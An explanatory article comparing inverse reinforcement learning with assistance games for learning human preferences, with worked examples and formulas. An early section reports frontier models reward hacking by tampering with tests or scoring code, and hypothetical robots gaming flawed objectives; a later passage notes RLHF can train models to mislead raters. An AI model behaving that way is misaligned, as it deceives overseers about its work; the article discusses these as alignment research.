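# Assistance Games and Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Two Ways to Learn Human Preferences

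## Learning what a person wants from what the person does

Inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games are two designs for a machine that must learn what a person wants. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the machine watches a person act, infers a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them) that would explain the actions, and then optimises it. In an assistance game, the person and the machine share one task and one reward function, but only the person knows the reward function, and the designer works out what both should do. Both designs belong to research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and both respond to the fact that people are bad at writing their goals down.

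*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) points out that nobody can directly code a program that steers a robot reliably through a cluttered room. Engineers instead state a goal as a quantity to maximise, and a general-purpose algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. This works very well when the goal is easy to state. In chess, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and programs trained on those numbers play better than any human. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) contrasts chess with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where it is unclear what the numbers should be.

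Plausible guesses at the reward values can go badly wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot each time it cleans up dirt. The best behaviour under that reward is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely. An objective can also be right about what it covers but leave something out. Hadfield-Menell's thesis describes a hypothetical coffee robot whose owner has written down a ranking of drinks. To free up money for fancy brewing equipment, the robot starts buying beans from black-market producers who wreck the environment, because its objective doesn't penalise crime or environmental damage.

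Real systems behave this way too. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, which measures AI models' capabilities, describes leading models that raised their scores on programming tasks by tampering with the tests or the scoring code. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards, like the vacuum robot's, from environments in which the reward is reasonable but the agent finds a bug. Engineers usually fix a flawed reward by rewriting it and a bug by patching the environment. But a machine that pursued what its designer wanted would not exploit either one.

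Hadfield-Menell expects wrong objectives to do more harm as AI improves, because people will use more capable systems where mistakes matter more, and those systems will be better at finding differences between the written objective and the intended one. This makes it appealing to leave part of the objective unspecified and have the machine learn that part from what people do.

### The basic concepts

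A **reward function** may be partly known. For example, the designer of a route planner may know that drivers care about time and scenery, but not how many extra minutes a given driver would spend for a view of the sea. The **reward parameter**, written θ, is the unknown quantity that completes the reward function, so learning what the person wants means learning θ.

A **policy** is a rule that specifies which action to take in each situation. "If there is dirt below, suck; otherwise drive on" is a policy for a vacuum robot.

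A **Markov decision process** (MDP) is the standard model of step-by-step choice. It has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. For the vacuum robot, the state is the position of the robot and of the dirt, the actions are moving, sucking and dumping, and the transition probabilities describe what each action is likely to lead to (suction sometimes fails). If the rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the value of a policy is the expected total

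r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest value available. Reinforcement learning finds good policies by trial and error when the reward is given. IRL runs the other way, from observed behaviour to the reward.

A **belief** is a probability distribution over something the machine cannot see, and **Bayesian updating** is the rule for revising it:

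P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) × P(θ)

Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want coffee or tea in the mornings. It assumes that someone who wants coffee goes to the left-hand cupboard first 80% of the time, and someone who wants tea does so only 20% of the time. When the owner goes to the left-hand cupboard first, the robot raises its probability of coffee from 50% to 80%. If the same thing happens the next morning, the probability rises to about 94%. Both updates depend on the 80% and 20% figures, which the robot assumed and did not observe. These figures are its **human model**, its assumption about how a person's preferences produce the person's actions. If coffee and tea are in fact kept in the same cupboard, the owner's choice of cupboard is no evidence of which drink they want, and the robot's 94% confidence is unfounded.

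A **partially observable MDP** (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent cannot see part of the state and has to act on its beliefs about it. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a POMDP in which a person clicks through folders on a desktop computer to open or save a file. The software assistant sees the current folder and every click, but not the destination. It forms a belief about the destination from the clicks and offers shortcuts. In any POMDP, the agent can in principle discard the history and act optimally using only its current belief.

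A **best response** is the policy that gets the highest reward against a given policy of the other player. When two people walk toward each other in a corridor and one always steps to her left, the other's best response is to step to his own left, so that they pass. If she always steps right instead, his best response is to step right too. Neither person has a best way to walk down the corridor until they know, or assume, what the other will do.

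### A short history

Russell (1998) posed the question behind IRL in a three-page conference paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. The task is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given a record of how it behaves, what it senses and how its environment works. Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first methods for doing this. They also encountered the main technical problem, which is that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits all behaviour, because no action is then worse than any other.

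Economists had inferred preferences from sequences of choices before inverse reinforcement learning did, starting at least with Rust's 1987 work. Rawat and Rust show that the two fields, which developed independently, arrived at closely related mathematics.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) soon gave IRL a practical purpose, which was to learn tasks that people can demonstrate much more easily than they can specify. To specify how to drive, for example, a person would have to write down how to trade off its various aims. The paper's algorithm learned policies that performed nearly as well as the expert's, even when it didn't recover the expert's actual reward function. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million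 trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

Work on assistance began separately. Fern and colleagues presented a first version of their model in 2007. Their assistant acts alongside the user rather than copying the user or taking over the task. The user has a hidden goal, such as a folder to reach or a dish to cook, and the model counts every reward from the user's point of view. The user's policy is a fixed part of the model and, in the 2014 version, need not be optimal in any sense. Because that policy is fixed, the machine faces a single-agent problem, called an **assistance POMDP**.

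In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dropped the assumption that the person follows a fixed policy. In their cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the person is a second player who can also take the machine into account when choosing a policy. Both players receive the same reward, so the person gains by teaching and the machine gains by learning, even though neither is an explicit objective. CIRL is also known as an assistance game, though Hadfield-Menell treats it as the simplest of a wider family of assistance games.

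Most AI developers went on to use a different method. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to play Atari games and perform simulated backflips by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour they preferred and estimating a reward from the answers. This method became reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and by 2022 it was the default way to train language models to behave as users like. RLHF is a form of **reward learning**, which means estimating a reward from human input and then optimising the estimate. An estimated reward can go wrong in much the same way as a handwritten one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a language model that learns to write long explanations because the estimated reward associates length with quality.

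### Serving a desire without adopting it

One natural objection to IRL, though not the only one, is that a robot could learn what a person wants and then pursue it for itself. A robot that watches people in the morning will correctly infer that they value coffee highly. If it then optimises the inferred reward function with itself in the person's place, it will get coffee for itself. On the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell describes a longer version, in which the robot observes a whole morning routine, then washes its own face and tries to drink its own coffee. The owner would like the robot to make the coffee while the owner is washing.

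The problem arises because "I have coffee" scores highly when "I" means the person, but the naive design rewards the robot for having coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this flaw "easily fixed". The designer gives the robot one permanent objective, to maximise the person's reward, and the robot uses what it learns about coffee only to pursue that objective. On the podcast, Hadfield-Menell calls the change "a minor tweak". It doesn't require an assistance game, since someone using plain IRL can define the reward over the person's situation ("the owner has coffee") and optimise that.

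The two approaches instead disagree about IRL's assumption that the person does the task as efficiently as possible, as if no robot were there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this the harder problem with IRL. Brewing a cup efficiently in front of a silent robot is a poor way to teach it to make coffee. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps, and perhaps show it where the spare coffee is and what to do about a pot left on the heating plate. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Standard IRL models neither the person's teaching nor the robot's questions.

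### The office-supplies task

The 2016 paper also contains a task that illustrates most of the disagreement and is small enough to work through by hand. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person, and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is the reward parameter. The person knows θ, but the robot knows only that it lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely (a uniform prior).

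The person moves first and can make two items in all. The robot sees what she made and then moves, with a much larger capacity: 90 of one item, or 50 of each. Then the task ends, and the total reward is the worth of everything the two of them have made. Writing each move as (paperclips, staples):

| Who moves | Move | Worth to the person | Worth if θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | (0, 2) | 2(1 − θ) | 0.4 |
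| Person | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Person | (2, 0) | 2θ | 1.6 |
| Robot | (0, 90) | 90(1 − θ) | 18 |
| Robot | (50, 50) | 50 | 50 |
| Robot | (90, 0) | 90θ | 72 |

The person's own output is worth at most 2, while the robot's can be worth up to 90, or almost nothing if it guesses wrong about a person with extreme tastes. The robot's safe choice is to make 50 of each, which is worth exactly 50 whatever θ is. The person's move therefore matters almost entirely for the information it gives the robot about θ. That information is limited, because she has only three moves to convey any number between 0 and 1. What the robot should conclude from seeing, say, one paperclip and one staple depends on the rule it assumes she used to choose them.

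### Three views

On one view, the machine should infer the reward first and optimise it afterwards. It treats the person's move as an **expert demonstration**, meaning behaviour that maximises the person's own immediate reward, perhaps with some mistakes, and ignores what an observer will learn from it. The machine uses the move to estimate the reward parameter θ, then chooses the best action under that estimate. Because learning and acting are separate steps, an engineer can work on each independently.

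On the rival view, the person and the robot are already in a game together, and a design that overlooks this loses reward that both could have had. A person who knows the robot will move next has a reason to choose her two items partly for their effect on its belief, and the robot should interpret her choice with that in mind. In longer tasks, the robot can also ask questions or delay a decision while it learns more, and it works out when this is worthwhile using the same calculation that it uses to choose its other actions.

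Others doubt that the choice between assistance games and inverse reinforcement learning matters much until someone has a sound model of human behaviour. Hadfield-Menell himself notes that with unlimited data a machine can learn how the physical world works, but it cannot learn a person's goals without an assumption about how goals lead to behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that even work that allows for human error has generally assumed that a person's policy is fixed over time, whereas people often learn as they go. Hadfield-Menell's thesis illustrates the problem with a robot that makes coffee. Its owner usually orders rich, high-calorie drinks but occasionally chooses a lighter one to stay within a weekly calorie budget. The robot's model includes the mistakes people make before their first coffee but not the budget, so the robot treats the lighter drinks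 as mistakes and starts making rich ones every day. Neither more data nor treating the interaction as a game will correct this while the budget is missing from the robot's model of what the owner might care about.

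## The case for inferring the reward first

The main IRL methods differ in how they model the human, and above all in how much error those models allow. All of them treat the human's behaviour as expert demonstration.

### A person who never makes mistakes

Ng and Russell assumed that the person's policy is optimal and worked out which reward functions would make it so. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the condition they proved. Number the actions so that the person's choice in every state is action 1. The person's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a and in every state,

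(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix, and P₁ and Pₐ hold the transition probabilities for the person's action and for the alternative. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state to someone who keeps acting as this person does. So the condition requires the person's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action would.

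The office-supplies task has only one human move, which makes the condition easy to check. If a person who never errs makes two staples, the staples must be worth at least as much to her as either alternative, so 2(1 − θ) ≥ 1 and 2(1 − θ) ≥ 2θ. Both inequalities simplify to θ ≤ 0.5. Her move rules out half the possible values of θ but doesn't show which of the remaining values is hers.

To choose among the rewards that remain, Ng and Russell added two preferences. They favoured rewards under which the person's action beats the next-best action by a wide margin, and they penalised large rewards, which pushes the reward of most states to zero. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then efficiently finds the reward that best satisfies these preferences. But the preferences are the designer's guesses about what rewards tend to look like, and the person's behaviour provides no evidence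 for them.

Human error is a bigger difficulty. Suppose a commuter misses her usual turning one morning and takes a slower road. Both routes can be optimal only under a reward function that makes them equally good, which they are not. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) points out that this problem is common. When behaviour is imperfect, there may be no reward function that makes it both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

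### Matching what the person achieves

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* avoids the problem by aiming for something easier than the true reward. It describes each state by a list of features, φ(s), such as which lane a car is in and whether it has just hit another car. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, θ · φ(s), with unknown weights θ. The value of a policy π is then θ · μ(π), where

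μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

is the policy's expected running total of each feature. If a robot's totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, its value is within ε of the expert's too. This holds whatever the weights are, provided their absolute sizes add up to at most 1. That is why the algorithm can nearly match the expert without recovering the expert's reward.

The algorithm has four steps:

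1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

The designer can then look through the policies and pick one, or have the robot choose among them at random in proportions that reproduce the expert's totals. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds, and that the number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states. This matters because realistic tasks have a huge number of states.

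They tested the method in a simulated car on a motorway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including hitting as many other cars as possible, and the algorithm recognisably imitated each one. The demonstrator does not have to be optimal for this to work. However, the features have to cover what the demonstrator cares about, and the method guarantees only performance close to the demonstrator's, however poor that is.

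### Allowing for mistakes

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the search for one best-fitting reward with a probability distribution over rewards. Their human model is **Boltzmann-rational**. The person chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value:

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β × Q*(s, a, θ))

Q* is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows her choices approach optimal. The machine multiplies together the probabilities of all the observed actions, then multiplies by the prior, to get its belief about θ.

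This no longer requires an infallible expert, but Ramachandran and Amir keep two other assumptions. The first is that the person is trying to maximise reward and is not exploring, which fails if she tries a strange dish out of curiosity. The second is that her policy stays the same over time, regardless of what she has seen or done before. This fails if she is still learning the task, or if she adjusts her behaviour when the robot misunderstands her.

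A simplified version of the office-supplies task shows how the inference works. Suppose a paperclip is worth θ, which is either 0.25 or 0.75. The robot considers these values equally likely, and β = 2. The person ignores the robot, so the value of each move is the worth of the two items she makes.

| Person's move (paperclips, staples) | Worth if θ = 0.25 | Probability if θ = 0.25 | Probability if θ = 0.75 |
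|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| (2, 0) | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.67 |

The first probability, for instance, is exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(2) + exp(1)) ≈ 0.67. If the person makes two staples, the robot's probability that θ = 0.25 rises from 0.5 to 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.09) ≈ 0.88. Its mean estimate of θ is then 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 0.75 ≈ 0.31. At that mean, 90 staples are worth 90 × 0.69 ≈ 62, compared with 50 for the mixed batch and about 28 for 90 paperclips, so the robot makes staples. If the person had made one of each, the robot would have learned nothing, because that move is equally likely under both values of θ, and it would have made the mixed batch.

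The conclusion depends on β, which the designer supplied. If β were below about 0.45, two staples would be such weak evidence that the robot should make the mixed batch after all.

Ziebart and colleagues apply a similar exponential rule to whole paths instead of single actions:

P(path | θ) = exp(θ · f) / Z(θ)

Here f is the path's total of each feature, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. They derive the rule from the principle of maximum entropy. Many distributions over paths match the person's average feature totals, and the principle is to choose the one that assumes the least beyond that match. When actions have predictable results, fitting θ is a well-behaved problem. The algorithm compares the totals in the data with the totals the current weights predict, adjusts the weights to shrink the gap, and repeats until they match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here too.

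The path model and the action model make different predictions. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model gives the separate route a probability of one half and the others a quarter each, because the driver first chooses between two roads that look equally good. Neither model is obviously the right description of a person, but a learner that uses the wrong one will mistake an effect of the road layout for a preference.

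Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on GPS recordings from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They fitted each model to a fifth of the usable trips and used it to predict the routes of the rest. The path model's predictions matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 77.3% for the action model and 72.4% for a rule that always predicts the fastest route. So most of the improvement over the fastest-route rule came from learning the drivers' preferences, and the form of the exponential rule made a much smaller difference.

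### Why the robot should optimise the average reward

In the office-supplies example, the robot used its mean estimate of θ. Optimising the most likely reward instead can give a worse result. Suppose the robot is 55% sure that θ = 0.25 and 45% sure that θ = 0.75. If it acts as though 0.25 were certain, it makes 90 staples, which are worth 67.5 if θ = 0.25 and 22.5 if θ = 0.75. Their expected value is about 47, less than that of the mixed batch, which is worth 50 in either case.

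Ramachandran and Amir proved that a robot in this position should always optimise the mean reward. The proof is short. Once a policy is fixed, so is how often the robot can expect to visit each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of those expected visits, each multiplied by the reward of the state:

V(π, R) = w(π) · R

The robot is uncertain about R but not about w(π), so the policy's expected value is w(π) · E[R], which is the value the policy would have if the mean reward were the true one. The policy that is best for the mean reward therefore also has the highest expected value under the robot's beliefs, and the robot needs only the mean of its distribution to choose a policy.

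The argument holds only if the robot has finished learning. If the robot could still receive information about θ, a good policy would respond to it, so how often it visited each state would depend on the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same result in their assistance game for the phase when the person has stopped acting and the robot works alone. A robot that finishes learning before it acts therefore loses nothing by inferring a distribution over rewards and optimising its mean.

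The mean is hard to calculate because there are far too many reward functions to check one by one. Ramachandran and Amir developed an algorithm, PolicyWalk, that takes a random walk through the possible rewards, spends more time near those that explain the behaviour well, and averages the ones it visits. It saves work by recalculating the optimal policy only when a step changes it. They tested it on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using two simulated experts. One had stopped learning before it reached the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk recovered rewards and policies substantially better than Ng and Russell's method did, even though neither expert made mistakes in the way the exponential rule assumes. It remained a standard point of comparison, and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests a newer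 sampler, ValueWalk, against it.

### When several rewards explain the same behaviour

A Boltzmann-rational model rules out the all-zero reward, which is always a possible answer in Ng and Russell's version of the problem. Under the model, someone with no preferences would choose at random, and people mostly don't. How often a person makes small and large mistakes also indicates how much they care. But the reward remains very ambiguous, even with the right human model and unlimited data.

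One source is **potential shaping**, which assigns any number Υ(s) to each state and adds γΥ(s′) − Υ(s) to the reward for every step from a state s to a state s′. Each step adds a term for the state the person enters, and the next step subtracts it when she leaves, so over a long run only the number for the starting state is left. That number is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

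This can be harmless, depending on how the machine stores the extra reward. Suppose a woman in a lift can press left to reach a floor with a café or right to reach an empty floor. Being at the café is worth 10 to her, and γ = 0.9, so pressing left is worth 9 and pressing right is worth 0. Now set Υ to 10 for the café floor and 0 elsewhere. The reward moves from being at the café to the step that leads there, which is now worth 9, and she behaves as before.

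If the machine records the 9 as a reward for arriving at the café floor, it will still take her to the café in any other building. But it could equally record the 9 as a reward for pressing the left button, which fits everything she has done in this lift. If an electrician then swaps the wires, a machine with the second reward will keep pressing left and take her to the empty floor.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom is left. Their person gets a small bonus for keeping her choices random, which leads to an exponential rule like the Boltzmann one. Suppose the machine knows her policy π, her β, her discount factor and the transition probabilities T perfectly. Then for any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

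f(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces precisely the observed behaviour, with the sum running over the possible next states s′. The function v turns out to be the value the person attaches to each state, and the behaviour puts no limits on it. A count of the unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 rewards to find. The behaviour supplies only 20 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each state have to add up to 1. The other 10 are free, one for each state.

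The formula also explains the problem in the lift example. It includes T, so a reward that fits one environment can depend on how that environment works. Cao and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as separating what the person gets now from what she expects to get later.

Watching a person in a second environment can show which reward she is pursuing. If the lift's buttons are rewired and she switches to the one that now goes to the café, she wanted the café. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect her choices. They also give conditions under which the reward can be determined by assuming that it depends only on states. In the lift, that assumption rules out a reward for pressing a button. These results are encouraging, but they assume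 that the person wants the same things in both environments and that the machine knows both of her policies exactly. A wrong model of how people choose also makes it harder to distinguish what they want from the mistakes they make.

If there is no second environment to observe, a Bayesian machine can at least represent its uncertainty. If it gives equal weight to the two explanations of the lift, both buttons have a mean reward of 4.5 after the rewiring. This is the right answer, because its past observations don't favour either button. A method that returns a single reward doesn't show this uncertainty.

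### What defenders of the two-step design can claim

The most practical argument for IRL is that the data often already exist. Neither the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who were doing their ordinary jobs, nor the drivers in the Google Maps application were trying to teach a learner. Arora and Doshi (2021) suggest using existing recordings of motorway traffic to learn how drivers trade speed against safety when another car merges in front of them. At least half of the expert-demonstration assumption holds for recordings like these, because although the drivers may have made mistakes, they were not adjusting their driving to influence a learner they knew nothing about. A design that treats their driving as teaching would be using the wrong human model.

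When people give demonstrations specifically for a robot to learn from, IRL only requires them to do the task. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) notes that experts can do this even if they don't know how to program a robot. An ideal lesson is harder to give, because the teacher has to predict what the robot will conclude from each possible action and choose accordingly. There is reason to doubt that many people will do this well.

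Defenders also argue that a reward is more useful than a copy of the behaviour. Motorway traffic is different every time, so a car that repeats the expert's exact movements will crash. In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, an agent had to find rewards scattered over a 128-by-128 grid. An imitator that copied the expert's action wherever it had seen one, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations than IRL to approach the expert's performance. Osa and colleagues describe how researchers used expert demonstrations to learn a cost function for where a four-legged robot should place its feet. The robot could then plan its steps on different terrain.

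The lift example shows a limit of this argument. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't require the true reward, but it covers only the environment in which the expert gave the demonstrations. Transfer to a new environment requires a reward that is also correct there. In practice, transfer depends as much on the designer choosing features that carry over, such as the slope of the ground under a foot, as on the algorithm.

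Engineers can also check a learned reward before a robot acts on it. Ziebart and colleagues, for example, could express what their model had learned as time penalties, in seconds, for different turns and types of road. When Abbeel and Ng drove politely, their algorithm found a weight of −0.077 for collisions and a positive weight for the right-hand lane. When they tried to hit other cars, the collision weight was +0.234, which would warn an engineer not to use that reward. But these weights need careful interpretation. When the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, the algorithm still gave collisions a slightly positive weight, 0.009. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the individual weights.

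The last advantage is that engineers can test each half of the system separately and replace one without rebuilding the other. The learning half produces a reward, which any reinforcement learning method can then optimise. Ziebart and colleagues tested their reward on thousands of trips that had not been used to learn it, without putting a car on the road. If a robot later behaves badly, its engineers can check whether the reward was wrong or the planner failed to optimise it. To methodical engineers, this seems a strong reason to keep the halves separate, even if a combined system would earn somewhat more reward in theory.

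### Language as a second source of evidence

The modern descendants of these methods deal with far more complicated rewards. In RLHF, the usual way to estimate a reward from people's choices between two answers, A and B, relies on the same exponential idea:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the difference between the two rewards affects the probability, so comparisons between answers to the same question leave the overall level of reward for that question undetermined. This is a milder form of the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues describe. Learning from comparisons is also slow. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) note in *Masked IRL* that each comparison provides at most one bit of information about the person's reward, and that RLHF often needs thousands of them to learn a single reward function.

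Their own method uses language models to learn more from each demonstration. Suppose a robot arm has to hand over a mug of coffee in a space with a person, a table and a laptop. If someone guides the arm along a curve, she may want it to avoid the laptop or stay close to the person, or she may just like curves. One sentence from her, such as "Stay away from the laptop", would rule out most of these possibilities.

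The robot's state consists of 19 numbers for the positions and rotations of the arm and the things around it. The language model GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks which of the 19 matter. During training, the algorithm randomly changes the numbers that supposedly don't matter and penalises the reward function if its output changes:

total loss = IRL loss + λ × (change in reward when irrelevant numbers change)

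The IRL loss is Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy objective, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a penalty, the demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong mark from GPT-4o. Deleting the numbers it marks irrelevant would be easier, but a single wrong mark would then hide something the robot needs.

Instructions can be ambiguous too. If the person says only "Stay away", a second language model, GPT-5, compares her demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If her path bends around the table, the model can infer that she meant to stay away from the table. If several readings fit the demonstration, it returns all of them, and the algorithm trains on each.

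In simulated and real-robot experiments, Hwang and colleagues found that their method performed up to 15% better than earlier IRL methods that use language, with up to 4.7 times less data. The preferences in the simulations came from a formula with five features, each of which the simulated person liked, disliked or ignored, giving 242 possible preferences. Real people can care about things that the robot's 19 numbers don't represent, and no instruction will help the robot learn those preferences.

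## The case for solving a shared game

In the methods covered so far, the robot learns from a person's actions, and she plays no further part once it starts work. In an assistance game, she remains as a second player, and solving the game includes working out how she behaves towards the robot.

### One round of the game

Hadfield-Menell's thesis illustrates the game with a kitchen. A person and a robot make a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. She wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). In each round, each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. The formal definition has eight parts:

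| Symbol | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | possible states of the world | 0, 1 or 2 prepared units of each ingredient |
| Aᴴ | the person's actions | prepare bread, meat or tomatoes, or do nothing |
| Aᴿ | the robot's actions | the same four |
| T | probabilities of the next state, given the state and both actions | each action adds its unit to the counter |
| Θ | possible values of the reward parameter θ | sandwich, soup |
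| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | the reward that both players receive | 1 if the dish she wants is ready, otherwise 0 |
| P₀ | prior over the starting state and θ | an empty counter, both dishes equally likely |
| γ | discount factor | finishing sooner is better |

Before play starts, a random draw from P₀ fixes the starting state and θ. Suppose she wants soup. She knows this, but the robot knows only that soup and a sandwich are equally likely. Both players see the empty counter and choose their actions at the same time. She prepares tomatoes, and the robot prepares bread, which either dish needs. Each then sees what the other did, and both receive a reward of 0 because no dish is ready. Since a sandwich needs no tomatoes, the robot updates its belief and is now certain she wants soup. In the next round she prepares the second unit of tomatoes, the robot prepares the meat, and the soup is ready.

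The reward counts towards the robot's total, but the robot doesn't see it. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' definition, the robot's policy can depend only on past states and actions. If the robot could see the rewards, it could find out what the human wants by trial and error, and the human's actions would matter much less as evidence.

Later papers vary the details of the game. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) has the person move first in every round, so the robot can respond to her move immediately. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets θ change from round to round and lets the assistant see the reward after it has acted. The reward parameter can also be much more complex than a choice between two dishes. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) suggests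 that for a coding assistant it could be a set of tests the finished program should pass. In the paper's experiments, it is the plan of a house in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities.

### An objective that stays the same

The robot's objective throughout the game is to maximise the person's true reward. When the tomatoes appear and the robot stops considering a sandwich, only its belief about θ has changed.

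A two-step design first learns a reward function and then plans to maximise it. The planning step does not refer back to the person, so if the learned function is wrong, later signs of her displeasure do not change the planner's objective. A robot in an assistance game is trying to maximise the person's actual reward, so it treats those signs as evidence about what that reward is.

Laidlaw and colleagues make a related criticism of RLHF. Raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful answers, so training a model to win approval can also train it to mislead. In an assistance game, approval is evidence about θ and has no value in itself, so the assistant has no reason to seek unearned approval. It can still misjudge what the human wants, such as when its model of her leaves out the possibility that she was fooled.

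Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the assistance game with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer must design pay so that an employee with his own desires does what the employer needs. The robot in an assistance game has no desires of its own, so all misalignment comes from what it doesn't know. But the robot's lack of desires is an assumption of the model. The game describes how a robot with the right objective should behave, and building such a robot is a separate problem.

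### The best pair and the best response

A policy for the person, πᴴ, and a policy for the robot, πᴿ, together produce an expected total reward:

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here Rₜ is the shared reward in round t, and the average is over both the possible values of θ and chance events. Researchers use "solving the game" for two different problems involving J.

One problem is to find the **optimal policy pair**, the πᴴ and πᴿ that together maximize J. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this pair as the best the two players could do if they could coordinate perfectly before the person learns what she wants.

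The other problem is to find the robot's best response πᴿ to a given πᴴ. This is the assistance POMDP, which Fern and colleagues call a hidden-goal MDP. The assistant faces one of several MDPs, one for each goal, and doesn't know which. The goal stays constant throughout the task, and each action the person takes is an observation that may help identify it.

The kitchen shows how much the choice of problem matters. Suppose the person acts as if she were alone. The order of preparation makes no difference to her, so she picks at random among the ingredients that her dish still needs. If she wants a sandwich, she starts with bread half the time. If she wants soup, she starts with bread a third of the time. When the robot sees bread, its probability that she wants a sandwich rises from 50% to only

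(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 60%

Meat gives the same result, and only tomatoes settle the question. The robot's best response is to use this weak evidence as well as it can, but it will sometimes guess wrong and waste food or time.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive a general formula for this limit. Suppose that k actions are equally good for the person's actual goal, and that all of them are also among the m equally good actions for a rival goal. If the robot gave her actual goal a probability of b beforehand and assumes that she acts as a perfect expert, then seeing one of the k actions raises that probability to

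mb / (mb + k(1 − b))

which is always below 1. In the kitchen, k = 2, m = 3 and b = 0.5, which gives 60% again. Assuming that she is more rational doesn't help, because the formula already assumes that she makes no mistakes.

Solving the shared game means choosing her policy as well as the robot's. If she always starts a sandwich with bread and soup with tomatoes, the robot can tell from her first action which dish she wants, and they finish either dish in two rounds. Hadfield-Menell compares this with three rounds when she doesn't follow such a rule. She loses nothing by following it, since the order never mattered to her. Starting with bread is now conclusive evidence of a sandwich, because she would have started soup with tomatoes. The robot's inference depends on her whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

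Only the pair problem explains why a person would teach the robot. In an assistance POMDP, the designer can give the person a fixed policy that includes teaching, and the robot will respond well to it. But the designer has then assumed the teaching, and the model gives the person no reason to teach, or to change how she teaches if the robot changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this as the key difference between their model and that of Fern and colleagues.

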